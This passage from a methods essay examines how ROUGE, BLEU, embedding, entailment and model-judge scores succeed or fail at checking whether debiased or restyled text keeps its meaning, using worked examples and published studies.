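In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) compared each summary with its source text, then looked for differences between groups. Working with the Dutch employment agency UWV, they started from 70 requests, such as applications for a mortgage or for parole. Each was about 120 words long and included arguments for and against approval. The researchers varied the applicant's age (three values), gender (two) and background (six), either stating the gender and background or implying them with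 one of four names. With seven sets of instructions in both English and Dutch, this made 176,400 prompts for the summarisation task, which they gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

After each model had written its summaries, a program masked the words that revealed the applicant's group. Huijzer and Chen then calculated ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L between each summary and its source. The differences between groups in ROUGE scores, length and tone were negligible.

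Here the gap in scores between groups matters more than the scores themselves. A large gap would suggest that the model condenses some people's requests more heavily than others'. A small gap is weaker evidence of fairness. For example, a model might copy 30 words from each of two applicants' requests, taking the arguments for approval from one and the arguments against from the other. The two summaries could have the same ROUGE scores but give anyone deciding on the requests very different impressions of the applicants.

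Huijzer and Chen checked this more directly by giving the masked summaries back to the models and asking whether to approve the request, yes or no. If the models had selected more favourable arguments for some groups, those groups should have got more approvals. The only statistically significant difference was that 25-year-olds were more likely than 65-year-olds to get a yes based on GPT-3.5's English summaries. The researchers note that with so many comparisons this could be a chance result. They place the difference among the prompts that used names in their results section, but among those that stated the applicant's group in their conclusion.

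The same models were clearly biased when they decided on the full, unmasked requests, generally favouring women, younger people and African-American applicants. So the even ROUGE scores and the follow-up check support a claim about how these models summarise, not about whether they are fair in general.

Huijzer and Chen also found that GPT-4o's ROUGE-2 scores were about twice as high as GPT-3.5's, which they interpret as greater fidelity to the source. This inference is risky because copying raises ROUGE-2, while an accurate summary in different words scores low. A longer summary can also score higher without being more accurate, since a 40-word summary of a 120-word request cannot have a ROUGE-1 recall above 0.33 even if it copies every word. One of the seven sets of instructions called for using only sentences or phrases from the source, which would raise ROUGE for any model that followed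 it.

A high score has a different meaning for each pair of texts:

| Texts compared | Meaning of a high score | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite and original | The rewriter kept most of the wording | The facts are intact |
| Rewrite and human rewrite | The wording is close to one editor's version | The system made the same corrections as the editor |
| Fair summary and human summaries | The system selected much of the wording that people selected | Readers will find the summary fair |
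| Answers about two groups | The model used similar wording for both | Both answers are accurate |
| Summary and source | The summary reuses much of the source's wording | The summary is balanced and accurate |

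## Which changes of meaning does word overlap miss, and which harmless ones does it punish?

A rewrite that states the opposite of its original can score close to 1, while one that states the same thing can score below 0.5. The table gives F1 scores for four rewrites of the ten-word sentence "The manager said the nurse did not follow the protocol". The scoring software ignores capitals, turns punctuation into spaces and does not stem words.

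| Rewrite | Same meaning? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager said the nurse did follow the protocol | No | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| The nurse said the manager did not follow the protocol | No | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| The manager said the nurse didn't follow the protocol | Yes | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| According to the manager, the protocol was not followed by the nurse | Yes | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

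Deleting "not" leaves nine words, all from the original and in the same order. Precision is 9/9, recall is 9/10, and F1 is 18/19, or 0.95. The formula gives "not" the same weight as one "the". ROUGE-2 falls further because the deletion removes two word pairs, "did not" and "not follow", and creates a new one, "did follow".

Swapping "manager" and "nurse" in "the manager said the nurse did not follow the protocol" keeps all ten words, so ROUGE-1 is 1. Seven of the nine adjacent word pairs remain, so ROUGE-2 is 7/9. They include "the manager" and "the nurse", because each noun still follows "the". ROUGE-L is 8/10 because the longest common subsequence, "the said the did not follow the protocol", omits both nouns.

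The contraction gets the same ROUGE-L score as the swap because the software splits "didn't" into "didn" and "t", neither of which matches "did" or "not". This harmless change therefore lowers the score four times as much as deleting the negation does.

The last rewrite has 12 words and shares seven with the original, including "the" three times. "Nurse" and "protocol" now appear in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence is only "the manager the not the". Recall is 5/10, precision 5/12, and F1 10/22, or 0.45. A stemmer would match "followed" with "follow" and raise F1 to 0.55, still far below the score of either false version.

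### Harmless rewording

Word-overlap scores are known to handle passive sentences poorly. *RoMe* (2022) describes five stress tests for automatic scores, one of which used 200 outputs in the passive. Nearly all the scores tracked human judgement poorly in these tests, and word-overlap scores such as BLEU were among the worst.

Synonyms cause the same trouble, especially in technical writing. Cohan and Goharian (2016), in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, argue that ROUGE underrates summaries that use different terms for the same concept. Their list of key facts from one set of biomedical summaries includes both "IDH1/2" and "isocitrate dehydrogenase 1 & 2", which name the same enzymes but share almost no words.

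*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the Jaccard index to measure random variation in models' output. It warns that the index has the same problems: it counts any difference in wording as drift, even when the meaning is the same, and can miss subtle changes of meaning.

Debiased rewrites can differ a lot in wording without readers noticing any extra loss of information. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed readers two kinds of GPT-4 rewrite, one written directly and one revised after GPT-4 had first criticised the text. Compared with the Wikipedia editors' versions, the direct rewrites had an average BLEU score of 0.64 and the revised ones 0.44. Yet readers reported removed information about equally often in the two kinds (41% and 42% of the time) and in the editors' own versions (40%). They also picked each kind over the editor's version as more neutral about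 70% of the time. Not all of the extra rewording was harmless, though, since readers noticed added information in 34% of the revised rewrites and 27% of the direct ones.

### Five kinds of error

The errors that matter most in a debiased text affect recall and precision differently. The fractions below are for ROUGE-L.

| Error | Change to the nurse sentence | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
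| Lost negation or hedge | Delete "not" | 9/10 | 9/9 | 0.95 |
| Reversed roles | Swap "manager" and "nurse" | 8/10 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Changed name or number | Replace "nurse" with "doctor" | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Dropped qualification | Delete "The manager said" | 7/10 | 7/7 | 0.82 |
| Added claim | Add "again" at the end | 10/10 | 10/11 | 0.95 |

**Negations and hedges.** A lost "not" lowers recall, and an added one lowers precision. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) give the example of adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver", which reverses the meaning but still gives a recall of 1, a precision of 7/8 and an F1 of 0.93. They attribute this to weighting all words equally, when a few words often carry most of the meaning.

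Hedges are harder to judge because debiasing often adds them on purpose. In one pair that Pryzant and colleagues collected, a Wikipedia editor changed "Go is the deepest game in the world" to "Go is one of the deepest games in the world". ROUGE-L is 0.78. A rewriter that made the opposite change, turning a modest claim into a boast, would also get 0.78, because swapping the two texts doesn't change F1. Recall and precision would swap values, but neither measures whether the claim needed softening.

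Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, tested this kind of error systematically by making 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes on car insurance and road safety. Each edit changed a sentence's legal force, for example by replacing "must" with "may", dropping a negation, multiplying an amount by ten or turning "all" into "some". On the Jaccard index, where identical sentences score 1, an original scored 0.93 on average against its edited version and 0.09 against an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. Changing what the law required therefore lowered the score only about 8% as much as substituting an unrelated sentence. Baral did not have lawyers rate the edits, but few people would dispute that replacing "must" with "may" changes a law's meaning.

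ROUGE-1 cannot detect reversed roles when the words stay the same, because it ignores word order. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores do fall, but they can also fall when a reordering is harmless. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduces a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words, some with the same meaning and some without. One of the paper's examples is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which score 1 on ROUGE-1, 0.67 on ROUGE-L and 0.40 on ROUGE-2. Leading models trained on earlier paraphrase datasets also struggled, classifying less than 40% of the *PAWS* pairs correctly. Adding *PAWS* examples to their training raised this to 85%.

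Replacing "nurse" with "doctor" lowers ROUGE recall and precision by the same amount as replacing "said" with "stated", even though the first change makes the sentence about a different person and the second barely affects its meaning.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested machine translation scores in *REBEAL*. They kept each translation fixed, put errors into the human reference text, and recorded how the scores changed. One score, chrF, counts shared runs of characters and goes up to 100. Reversing a negation lowered it by about 5 points on average, but swapping names raised it by 43. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the score rewards the error. But swapping a name should not make two texts so much more alike, and the rise was largest where the fewest names had changed. The altered reference texts probably differed from the clean ones in some other way, so this result is weak evidence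 of how overlap scores treat names.

**Dropped qualifications.** Deleting "The manager said" turns an allegation into a fact, but it lowers only recall, just as deleting three words of abuse would. Pryzant and colleagues told their system which word to edit in the headline "Paul Ryan desperately searches for a new focus amid Russia scandal". When they chose "desperately", the system deleted it and made the headline more neutral, but when they chose "scandal", it deleted that and left the headline ending with "amid Russia". Both rewrites keep ten of the eleven words and score 0.95.

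**Added claims.** Adding "again" to the nurse sentence implies that the nurse had broken the protocol before. Recall stays at 1 and precision drops slightly, but precision would also drop if the rewriter had added "reportedly" or "please".

Overlap can also miss rewrites that make no sense. One headline in the study by Pryzant and colleagues said that an attacker had shouted something "that proves terrorism is still here". The human editor changed "proves" to "may prove", and the study's system changed it to "may may". Without stemming, both versions share 15 of the original's 16 words, and both score 0.91.

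### Why long texts hide all five

If a rewriter deletes one word from a text of *n* words, recall is (n − 1)/n, precision is 1, and

F1 = 2(n − 1) ÷ (2n − 1)

This score is 0.95 for the ten-word nurse sentence. For a 400-word reference letter it is 0.999, which most papers would round to 1.00. Swapping two people's names once in the letter might lower ROUGE-L to 0.995. Putting one ten-word sentence into the passive, as in the nurse example, would lower it to about 0.985, so the harmless change would still score lower.

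Real rewrites also contain intended changes, which hide the errors further. If a rewriter correctly replaces 30 of the letter's 400 words, the score is 0.925. If it also deletes a "not", the score is 0.924, and nobody could tell from that number that something had gone wrong.

Scoring each sentence separately helps a little, because losing a "not" then lowers a short sentence's score by about five points. But the software first has to match each sentence with its rewrite, and a sentence that has lost a "not" still scores higher than one with a new pronoun and a new verb form.

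### The copying problem

An unchanged text gets a perfect ROUGE score against the original, and no real debiasing can beat that.

Comparing the output with a human rewrite doesn't fully solve the problem. Pryzant and colleagues tested their systems on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences in which an editor had changed or deleted one word. They measured BLEU against the editor's version (100 is a perfect match) and accuracy, the share of outputs identical to that version. Raters also scored each output's bias relative to the original from −2 to 2, where a negative number means less bias.

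| System | BLEU | Accuracy | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the original | 91.33 | 0% | not rated |
| Back-translation, adapted for style | 84.95 | 9.92% | −0.390 |
| Transformer translation model | 86.40 | 24.34% | −0.458 |
| Delete and retrieve | 88.46 | 14.50% | −0.456 |
| Older neural translation model | 89.03 | 23.93% | −0.436 |
| Modular system by Pryzant and colleagues | 93.52 | 45.80% | −0.467 |
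| Concurrent system by Pryzant and colleagues | 93.94 | 44.87% | −0.423 |

Leaving the sentences unedited scored higher on BLEU than four trained systems, although raters found that all four reduced bias. It also scored within three points of the best system. The sentences averaged 26 words, so an unedited sentence already matches nearly all of the editor's version, and a system that fixes the biased word but rephrases something else loses more overlap than it gains.

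Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 of their systems' errors by hand. In 38%, the system had changed nothing. In another 42%, it had made a different change from the editor's, and 80% of those changes were valid ways of neutralising the sentence. ROUGE against the original would give the unchanged sentences a perfect score and penalise the changed ones.

Other kinds of rewriting have the same problem. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) compared unchanged sentences with versions that people had split into shorter ones. Against eight human reference texts, the unchanged sentences scored 94.63 BLEU and the split versions scored 73.03. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) examined the task of turning positive Yelp reviews into negative ones or the reverse. Unchanged reviews scored much higher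 against human rewrites than the best systems' output did.

The usual remedy is to report a second score for whether the bias or style has changed, as Pryzant and colleagues did. This catches a system that copies everything, but it is less reliable against deliberate gaming. In *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019), researchers replaced part of a system's output with duplicates of sentences that happened to share many words with the inputs. This raised the measured style accuracy to 100% and improved BLEU, although the system was no better. A BLEU score of 89 looks good on its own but is lower than the 91 that the untouched text gets, so it also helps to report the score for copying next to the others.

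### When fair wording changes many words

Copying scores so well in English partly because English needs few changes. "They" can replace "he" or "she", and most job titles have no gender. In German, nouns for people usually have a gender, and their articles and adjectives have to agree with it.

Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, trained a model to rewrite German so that it names all genders. This is often done with an asterisk, so "mit einem Schüler" ("with a pupil", masculine) becomes "mit einem\*r Schüler\*in". The ROUGE-1 score for a correct rewrite like this depends on how the software treats the asterisk. The rewrite changes two words in their 13-word example sentence, so if the software splits only at spaces, F1 is 11/13, or 0.85. If it turns asterisks into spaces, "einem" and "Schüler" still match, the new endings count as two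 extra words, and F1 is 0.93.

Amrhein and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of words to replace, delete or insert to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the reference text. On 1,200 German news sentences with gendered words, the originals differed from the gender-fair reference texts by 20.56%, compared with about 9% to 14% in four English test sets. A perfect German rewrite would therefore change about a fifth of the words, so a ROUGE-1 score of 0.95 against the original would usually mean the rewriter had left much of the biased wording in place. The same score could be about right for a lightly gendered English text.

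The best German model still had a word error rate of 13.18% against the reference texts, while English rewriters got below 1%. Most of the German model's errors were in the singular, where the rate was 19.69%, compared with 4.67% in the plural.

To test whether such imperfect rewrites were useful, Amrhein and colleagues recruited 294 volunteers, mostly through groups that oppose gender discrimination. Each read six paragraphs, some original, some rewritten by the model and some edited by a person, and rated how gender-fair they were from 1 to 5. The averages were 1.79 for the originals, 2.93 for the model's rewrites and 3.98 for the human edits. The model closed about half the gap in ratings, although it removed only about a third of the word differences on the news sentences. This comparison is rough because the texts were different, but it suggests that counting words understated the improvement.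 The volunteers rated fairness, not content, so the study doesn't show whether the model's rewrites kept the meaning.

About two-thirds of the volunteers also disagreed that they would prefer an error-free text that was not gender-fair to one with mistakes in its gender-fair wording. People less interested in the issue might well answer differently.

### The case for overlap scores

Given all this, it may seem odd that researchers still use ROUGE to check rewrites. But they have good reasons to.

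ROUGE-L takes very little computation. To compare two 400-word letters, an ordinary computer fills in a grid of 160,000 cells in a fraction of a second.

A ROUGE score will be the same years later, whereas a commercial model's score can change when the company updates or withdraws the model. Anyone can also list the words that did not match in a letter that scores 0.92, and a missing "not" is easy to spot in that list even though it barely affects the score.

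Overlap scores also have no learned biases about people, which is important when checking debiased text. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) compares five n-gram scores, including ROUGE-1, with five based on language models. One test used the reference text "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help" and replaced the second "the nurse" with "she" or "he". The sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, so both versions should score the same, and ROUGE-1 gives both 0.84. BERTScore, which matches words by comparing their vectors, gave the "she" version 72.5 out of 100 and the "he" version 53.4. In a sentence about a manager who was "more senior" than an attendant, BERTScore gave "he" the higher score, 71.0 to 44.4.

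Across 396 such pairs about gender, the model-based scores differed by 7 to 21 points on average, and the n-gram scores by less than 1.3. A developer who used a model-based score to choose between rewriting systems could reward the stereotypes that the systems were supposed to remove. The n-gram scores differed more for age and socioeconomic status, but only because those tests changed more of the words.

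Learned scores can be less sensitive to errors than word overlap. On Baral's legal edits, seven embedding-based measures used only 2% to 4% of their range, at most about half as much as the Jaccard index. This is probably because "must" and "may" appear in similar contexts and so get similar vectors, while a word count treats them as completely different.

Word overlap is most reliable for catching large errors. If a model stops halfway through a letter, recall falls to about 0.5 while precision stays at 1. If it writes about something else, both fall sharply. In tests by Kim and colleagues, chrF fell by 27 points on average when a neighbouring sentence replaced the reference text and by 40 when a translation into the wrong language did, and the score changed in almost every case. Two of the strongest learned metrics scored the wrong-language text above the correct one in 12% and 14% of cases.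 Baral points out that telling identical texts from unrelated ones is an easy test, which any count of shared words will pass. Still, a rewriting tool that runs on thousands of documents will sometimes cut one off or return the wrong text, and ROUGE can find those cases with little computation.

Some researchers use ROUGE only to measure how much a text has changed, which suits it better. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) describes a system that corrects false claims by generating several candidates and ranking them. The system uses ROUGE-L against the original claim to measure how little each candidate changed, and a separate entailment check to assess whether the evidence supports the candidate.

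## Do overlap scores agree with human readers?

A developer could still rely on ROUGE even though it misses a lost "not", if such errors are rare and the score usually rises and falls with readers' judgements. Researchers test this by asking people to rate how well each rewrite keeps the original's meaning, scoring the same rewrites automatically, and calculating the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the highest scores go with the lowest ratings. Pearson's correlation uses the actual values, while Spearman's uses only their rank order.

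Agreement with human readers varies a lot between tasks. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports agreement ranging from about 0.4 for word-overlap scores on summaries to over 0.9 for scores trained on human ratings of translations.

### Ratings of debiased text

Pryzant and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human ratings of their debiased Wikipedia sentences. BLEU, measured against the editor's version, had a correlation of 0.16 with ratings of meaning and 0.65 with ratings of fluency. The paper labels these figures both as Spearman correlations and as R², the square of a correlation, so the correlation for meaning could be 0.4. The researchers concluded that BLEU was no substitute for human judgement. Of the eight systems that people rated, the Transformer translation model had the second-lowest BLEU score but the second-best rating for meaning.

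Part of the weak agreement between overlap scores and human ratings comes from the ratings themselves. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.65 for fluency but only 0.33 for meaning. No score can closely follow ratings that the raters themselves dispute. The scale, which ran from 0 for "identical" to 4 for "totally different", also made no allowance for changes the editor intended. The Wikipedia editors' own versions averaged 1.13, further from "identical" than the best system's 0.76. Raters apparently counted the removal of bias as a change of meaning, which favours systems that edit less.

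No later study seems to test overlap scores against ratings of content in debiased text. Islam had one person rate 160 pairs of messages, but for how unequal their framing was, not for whether the facts had survived. That person gave hidden repeats exactly the same rating only 54% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues did collect ratings of content, but they did not calculate their correlation with overlap scores.

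Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks in which the writer also has to change one property of a text and keep the rest, such as making it less toxic, more formal, simpler or more positive. Detoxification is probably the closest to debiasing. Sentiment transfer is further away, because turning a complaint into a compliment changes much of what the text asserts.

### Older data and a new test

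Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, compared eight automatic measures with human ratings from several such tasks. They began with existing datasets. Five of these contain rewrites by automatic systems, and BLEU against the original did fairly well on all of them:

| Task | Rated rewrites | Correlation of BLEU with content ratings |
|---|---|---|
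| Making reviews positive or negative | 2,928 | 0.50 |
| Making text formal or informal | 640 | 0.47 |
| Making inappropriate arguments appropriate | 1,350 | 0.59 |
| Rewriting medical text for experts or laypeople | 3,800 | 0.58 |
| Simplifying sentences | 135 | 0.68 |

BLEU averaged 0.57. METEOR, an overlap score that also matches synonyms and word stems, averaged 0.56. Llama 3, used as a judge, averaged 0.64, which is not much better given that its instructions named the intended change of style and BLEU doesn't use that information. Pauli and colleagues suspected that BLEU's weakness didn't show up in the existing datasets, so they built a new dataset of 500 samples.

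Each original in the new set has two rewrites. One changes the style greatly, with a lot of new wording, but keeps the content. The other changes the style only a little and stays close to the original wording, but deliberately substitutes, omits or adds a piece of information.

The researchers wrote 100 samples by hand. Half detoxify comments and half change the sentiment of news headlines. GPT-4o-mini generated the other 400, which make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and slang more formal. For the emails, it wrote impolite sentences, then a "very polite" version of each and another that was "just a bit more polite". The researchers then told it to put a mistake into the slightly more polite version.

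One of the handwritten originals is "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". The bold rewrite is "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch", and the timid one is "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". Without stemming, ROUGE-L F1 is 0.32 for the bold rewrite and 0.67 for the timid one, even though the timid one names the wrong guest. The bold rewrite also adds a claim about ties between the countries, which shows how hard it is to change a text boldly without changing its content.

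Three people rated each rewrite from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good") for content and for style. Their instructions named the intended change and told them to judge only the content unrelated to it. Krippendorff's alpha for content was 0.768, more than twice the figure for meaning in the Wikipedia study. The clearer instructions probably helped, and people may also agree more easily about a planted error than about a subtle shift in wording.

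On this set, BLEU's correlation with the ratings became negative:

| Measure | Older data, system rewrites | Older data, human rewrites | New set, all | New set, detoxifying | New set, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.82 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3 judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The two largest negative correlations for BLEU come from the handwritten samples, which number only 50 per task. On the four tasks that GPT-4o-mini generated, BLEU's correlations were between −0.05 and −0.21, so there it was closer to useless than to reliably wrong. BLEU's correlations were still negative when the handwritten samples were compared with a human rewrite, at −0.45 for detoxifying and −0.50 for sentiment.

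The paper's main text describes the judge as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but an appendix lists an 8-billion-parameter model. Anyone hoping to get 0.82 from the smaller model should check which one the researchers used.

### Why the correlation changed sign

Pauli and colleagues suggest that in the older system rewrites, the successful ones happened to stay close to the original and the failures did not. Closeness then predicts quality without measuring it. An invented example with four kinds of rewrite shows how much this matters:

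| Rewrite | Overlap with the original | Content rating |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit, content kept | 0.9 | 5 |
| Garbled output | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bold rewrite, content kept | 0.4 | 5 |
| Light edit with a factual error | 0.9 | 1 |

If a dataset contains only light, accurate edits and garbled output, the correlation between ROUGE scores and human ratings is 1. If it contains only bold, accurate rewrites and light edits with errors, the correlation is −1. With equal numbers of all four kinds, it is 0.16. The correlation changes only because the mix of rewrites changes, since each kind gets the same ROUGE score and the same human rating in every dataset.

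The older ratings partly support this explanation. Ratings of fluency and content had a correlation of 0.71 in the formality data and 0.76 in the simplification data, so rewrites with broken grammar had usually lost meaning as well. A score that detects garbled text would do well on both datasets. But in the data on inappropriate arguments, fluency and content were unrelated and BLEU still reached 0.59, so garbled text cannot fully explain that result.

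*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), the study that produced the formality ratings, found that all its systems' outputs shared more n-grams with the original than human rewrites did. Agreement between automatic scores and people fell when the researchers compared only the best systems, but stayed stable when they compared only the worst. A narrower range of quality can lower a correlation by itself, but that should have affected the worst systems too. Overlap scores are therefore probably less informative about today's models, which seldom produce garbled sentences, than about the systems of 2019.

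### Is the new test unfair?

Pauli and colleagues designed their test to defeat similarity scores. Each accurate rewrite uses a lot of new wording and each inaccurate one uses little, so any score that rewards closeness will tend to rate the inaccurate one higher. The figure of −0.82 therefore gives almost no indication of how often BLEU would mislead someone checking ordinary rewrites.

But the test does show that BLEU's good results on the older data did not come from an ability to separate content from style, because they did not hold when the mix of rewrites changed. The judge's 0.82 also shows that the task was possible. The combination of rewrites on which BLEU fails can occur in practice. For example, a newsroom might be choosing between a tool that rephrases freely and one that edits lightly but sometimes invents a detail, and the second would get the higher overlap score.

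The best recent evidence on ordinary rewrites is more favourable to simple scores. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, had nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1, rewrite texts in the style of other texts. The study covered ten languages and used no planted errors. Three people rated each rewrite for invented content. The researchers then tested 32 automatic measures on about 1,000 originals, each with two rewrites.

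Edit distance, one of the simplest measures, works like the word error rate but counts changed characters instead of words. The more characters a model changed, the more content it tended to invent. The Spearman correlation was 0.41, not far below the figure of about 0.50 for the best model judges.

Edit distance also did well in comparisons between two rewrites of the same text. Jangra and de Wynter took 251 pairs in which raters clearly found one rewrite more accurate, and measured agreement with the raters by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Edit distance scored 0.75 and the best judge scored 0.93.

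However, all the measures did worse at predicting the ratings in Bengali, Korean, French and English, where between 84% and 94% of the rewrites got the best possible rating for content. Someone checking a good debiasing tool would also be looking for a few bad rewrites among many accurate ones. And simple measures came close to the judges after the researchers had fitted each measure to human ratings in each language, which a developer with no ratings cannot do.

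### How ROUGE itself performs

Pauli and colleagues did not test ROUGE, and neither did Jangra and de Wynter. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, did. Their data consisted of rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and some older models that changed the sentiment of a sentence or removed toxic language. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings of content:

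| Task | ROUGE-L against the original | ROUGE-L against a human rewrite | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment, Hindi | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Sentiment, Bengali | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Detoxification, English | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Detoxification, Hindi | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

All the correlations for ROUGE-L are positive, but most are weak. English detoxification is the closest of the five to debiasing English text, and its correlation for source-based ROUGE-L is 0.22. Differences in ROUGE-L therefore account for about 5% of the variation in ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.05). In Hindi detoxification, ROUGE-L did as well as GPT-4, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain why.

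The Spearman rank correlations for English are even lower, at 0.25 for sentiment and 0.12 for detoxification. When the Pearson correlation is well above the Spearman, a few extreme cases may account for much of the agreement. That would be consistent with a score that can detect very bad rewrites but cannot rank the acceptable ones.

ROUGE-L did at least as well as ROUGE-2 on all five tasks when both used the original, and better than BLEU on four. The differences from BLEU were small, at most 0.15, so BLEU results from other studies are a reasonable guide to ROUGE.

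For all five tasks, ROUGE-L scores agreed better with human ratings when computed against the original text than against a human rewrite. Pauli and colleagues found the same for BLEU, whose correlation with human ratings on the formality data was 0.47 against the original and 0.27 against a human rewrite. A sentence usually has many good rewrites, so a good one can score low because it differs from the human rewrite. Comparing with the original also gives copied text a high score, but that does no harm here because the ratings concern only content.

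### Do readers also prefer small changes?

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, used the largest set of human ratings of detoxified text. Twenty systems had each rewritten up to 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, including Amharic and Ukrainian. Native speakers then judged, yes or no, whether the rewrite kept the original's meaning in each of 16,600 pairs.

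Protasov and colleagues tested chrF, the score based on shared runs of characters, but they did not test ROUGE either. chrF was surprisingly competitive as a measure of content in Arabic, German and Ukrainian. They suggest that it works when a system can detoxify a sentence by replacing a word or two. Earlier work on these data had used chrF to measure fluency, but it had almost no correlation with the fluency ratings in five languages.

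They also expected that comparing a rewrite with a human one would work better than comparing it with the toxic original, because detoxification often requires substantial rewording. But embedding similarity to the original agreed best with the raters in five of the nine languages. They suggest that raters may favour rewrites that stay close to the original and penalise good paraphrases. If so, overlap scores sometimes agree with readers because small edits rate well on both, rather than because both reflect the same errors. The Wikipedia raters may have done something similar when they judged the editors' own versions to be further from the original than the best system's.

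Other studies suggest that readers are more tolerant of rewording. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), which concerns a small Microsoft language model, had raters judge how well rewrites preserved information. They generally accepted reordered sentences and substituted words, but strongly penalised subtle changes of fact, changes in implied intent and unsupported inferences. ROUGE-L tends to penalise reordering and substitution more heavily than these errors.

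Readers' judgements also depend on how much of the text they can see. In *Don't Take This Out of Context!* (2023), people preferred rewrites that took the surrounding text into account, and thought these kept the intended meaning better. Common measures of word overlap and semantic similarity, which score the sentence alone, did not match people's preferences in formality, sentiment or toxicity tasks. The paper recommends that researchers stop using such measures for stylistic rewriting.

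### Ranking systems and checking single texts

Overlap scores can be more useful for comparing systems than for judging individual rewrites, because errors partly cancel out over hundreds of texts. Pauli and colleagues averaged each system's scores in the older datasets and checked whether the measures put the systems in the same order as people did. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. BLEU got 0.61 for the 12 sets of sentiment rewrites, slightly above the Llama 3 judge's 0.52, and 0.87 for the six sets of rewritten arguments, where the judge got 1. For the eight sets of formality rewrites, BLEU got 0.36 and the judge got 0.91.

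When an editor has to approve a single reference letter, a measure's errors can't average out, so their direction matters as well as their size. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which studied simplified legal sentences, found that most existing measures had a low to moderate correlation with human ratings of meaning and regularly scored rewrites higher than people did. Scores that are too high let bad rewrites through, while scores that are too low make the check stricter than it needs to be.

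## What do embedding, entailment and model-judge checks add?

ROUGE treats "didn't" and "did not" as different because it only compares strings of letters. Embedding, entailment and model-judge checks use a trained model, so they can often recognise a paraphrase. But the model's errors, including stereotypes from its training text, can affect the score.

### Comparing vectors

The simplest of these checks turns each text into a vector and measures the angle between the two vectors. For vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

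cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The cosine of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Islam calculates it with the MPNet model and flags any rewrite whose cosine with the original is below 0.80.

Cosine similarity is good at detecting a change of subject, but it can miss a negation because a sentence and its negation have the same subject. In Baral's test on legal sentences, embedding measures changed even less than word counts after edits such as "must" to "may". A single vector also represents the whole text, so one wrong fact in a long letter will probably move it very little.

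BERTScore compares the texts word by word, using a language model to give each word a vector that depends on the words around it. It matches each word in the rewrite to the most similar word in the original, and the average similarity of these matches is the precision. Matching each word in the original to the most similar word in the rewrite gives the recall, and F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

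BERTScore works roughly like ROUGE-1 with partial credit. If "parents" replaces "mothers", ROUGE gives no credit for that word, while BERTScore might give 0.9. But BERTScore might give "children" nearly as much, because "children" and "mothers" are related and fit the same sentence.

Partial credit can also hide an error. Suppose a rewriter deletes "not" from "The manager said the nurse did not follow the protocol". ROUGE-1 F1 is then 0.95. For BERTScore, take invented similarities of 0.98 for each of the nine remaining words and 0.6 for the closest match to "not". Precision is 0.98, recall is 0.94 and F1 is 0.96, so BERTScore can penalise a lost negation even less than ROUGE-1 does.

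### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The order matters, so a full check runs the model twice, once in each order. Islam uses the lower of the two entailment probabilities as the agreement score and the higher of the two contradiction probabilities as the risk score. An agreement score below 0.50 or a risk score above 0.50 flags the rewrite.

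The table gives the answers a careful reader might give for four edits to "The manager said the male nurse did not follow the protocol".

| Edit | Does the rewrite follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|
| Change "did not" to "didn't" | Yes | Yes |
| Delete "male" | Yes | No |
| Add "again" at the end | No | Yes |
| Delete "not" | No, they conflict | No, they conflict |

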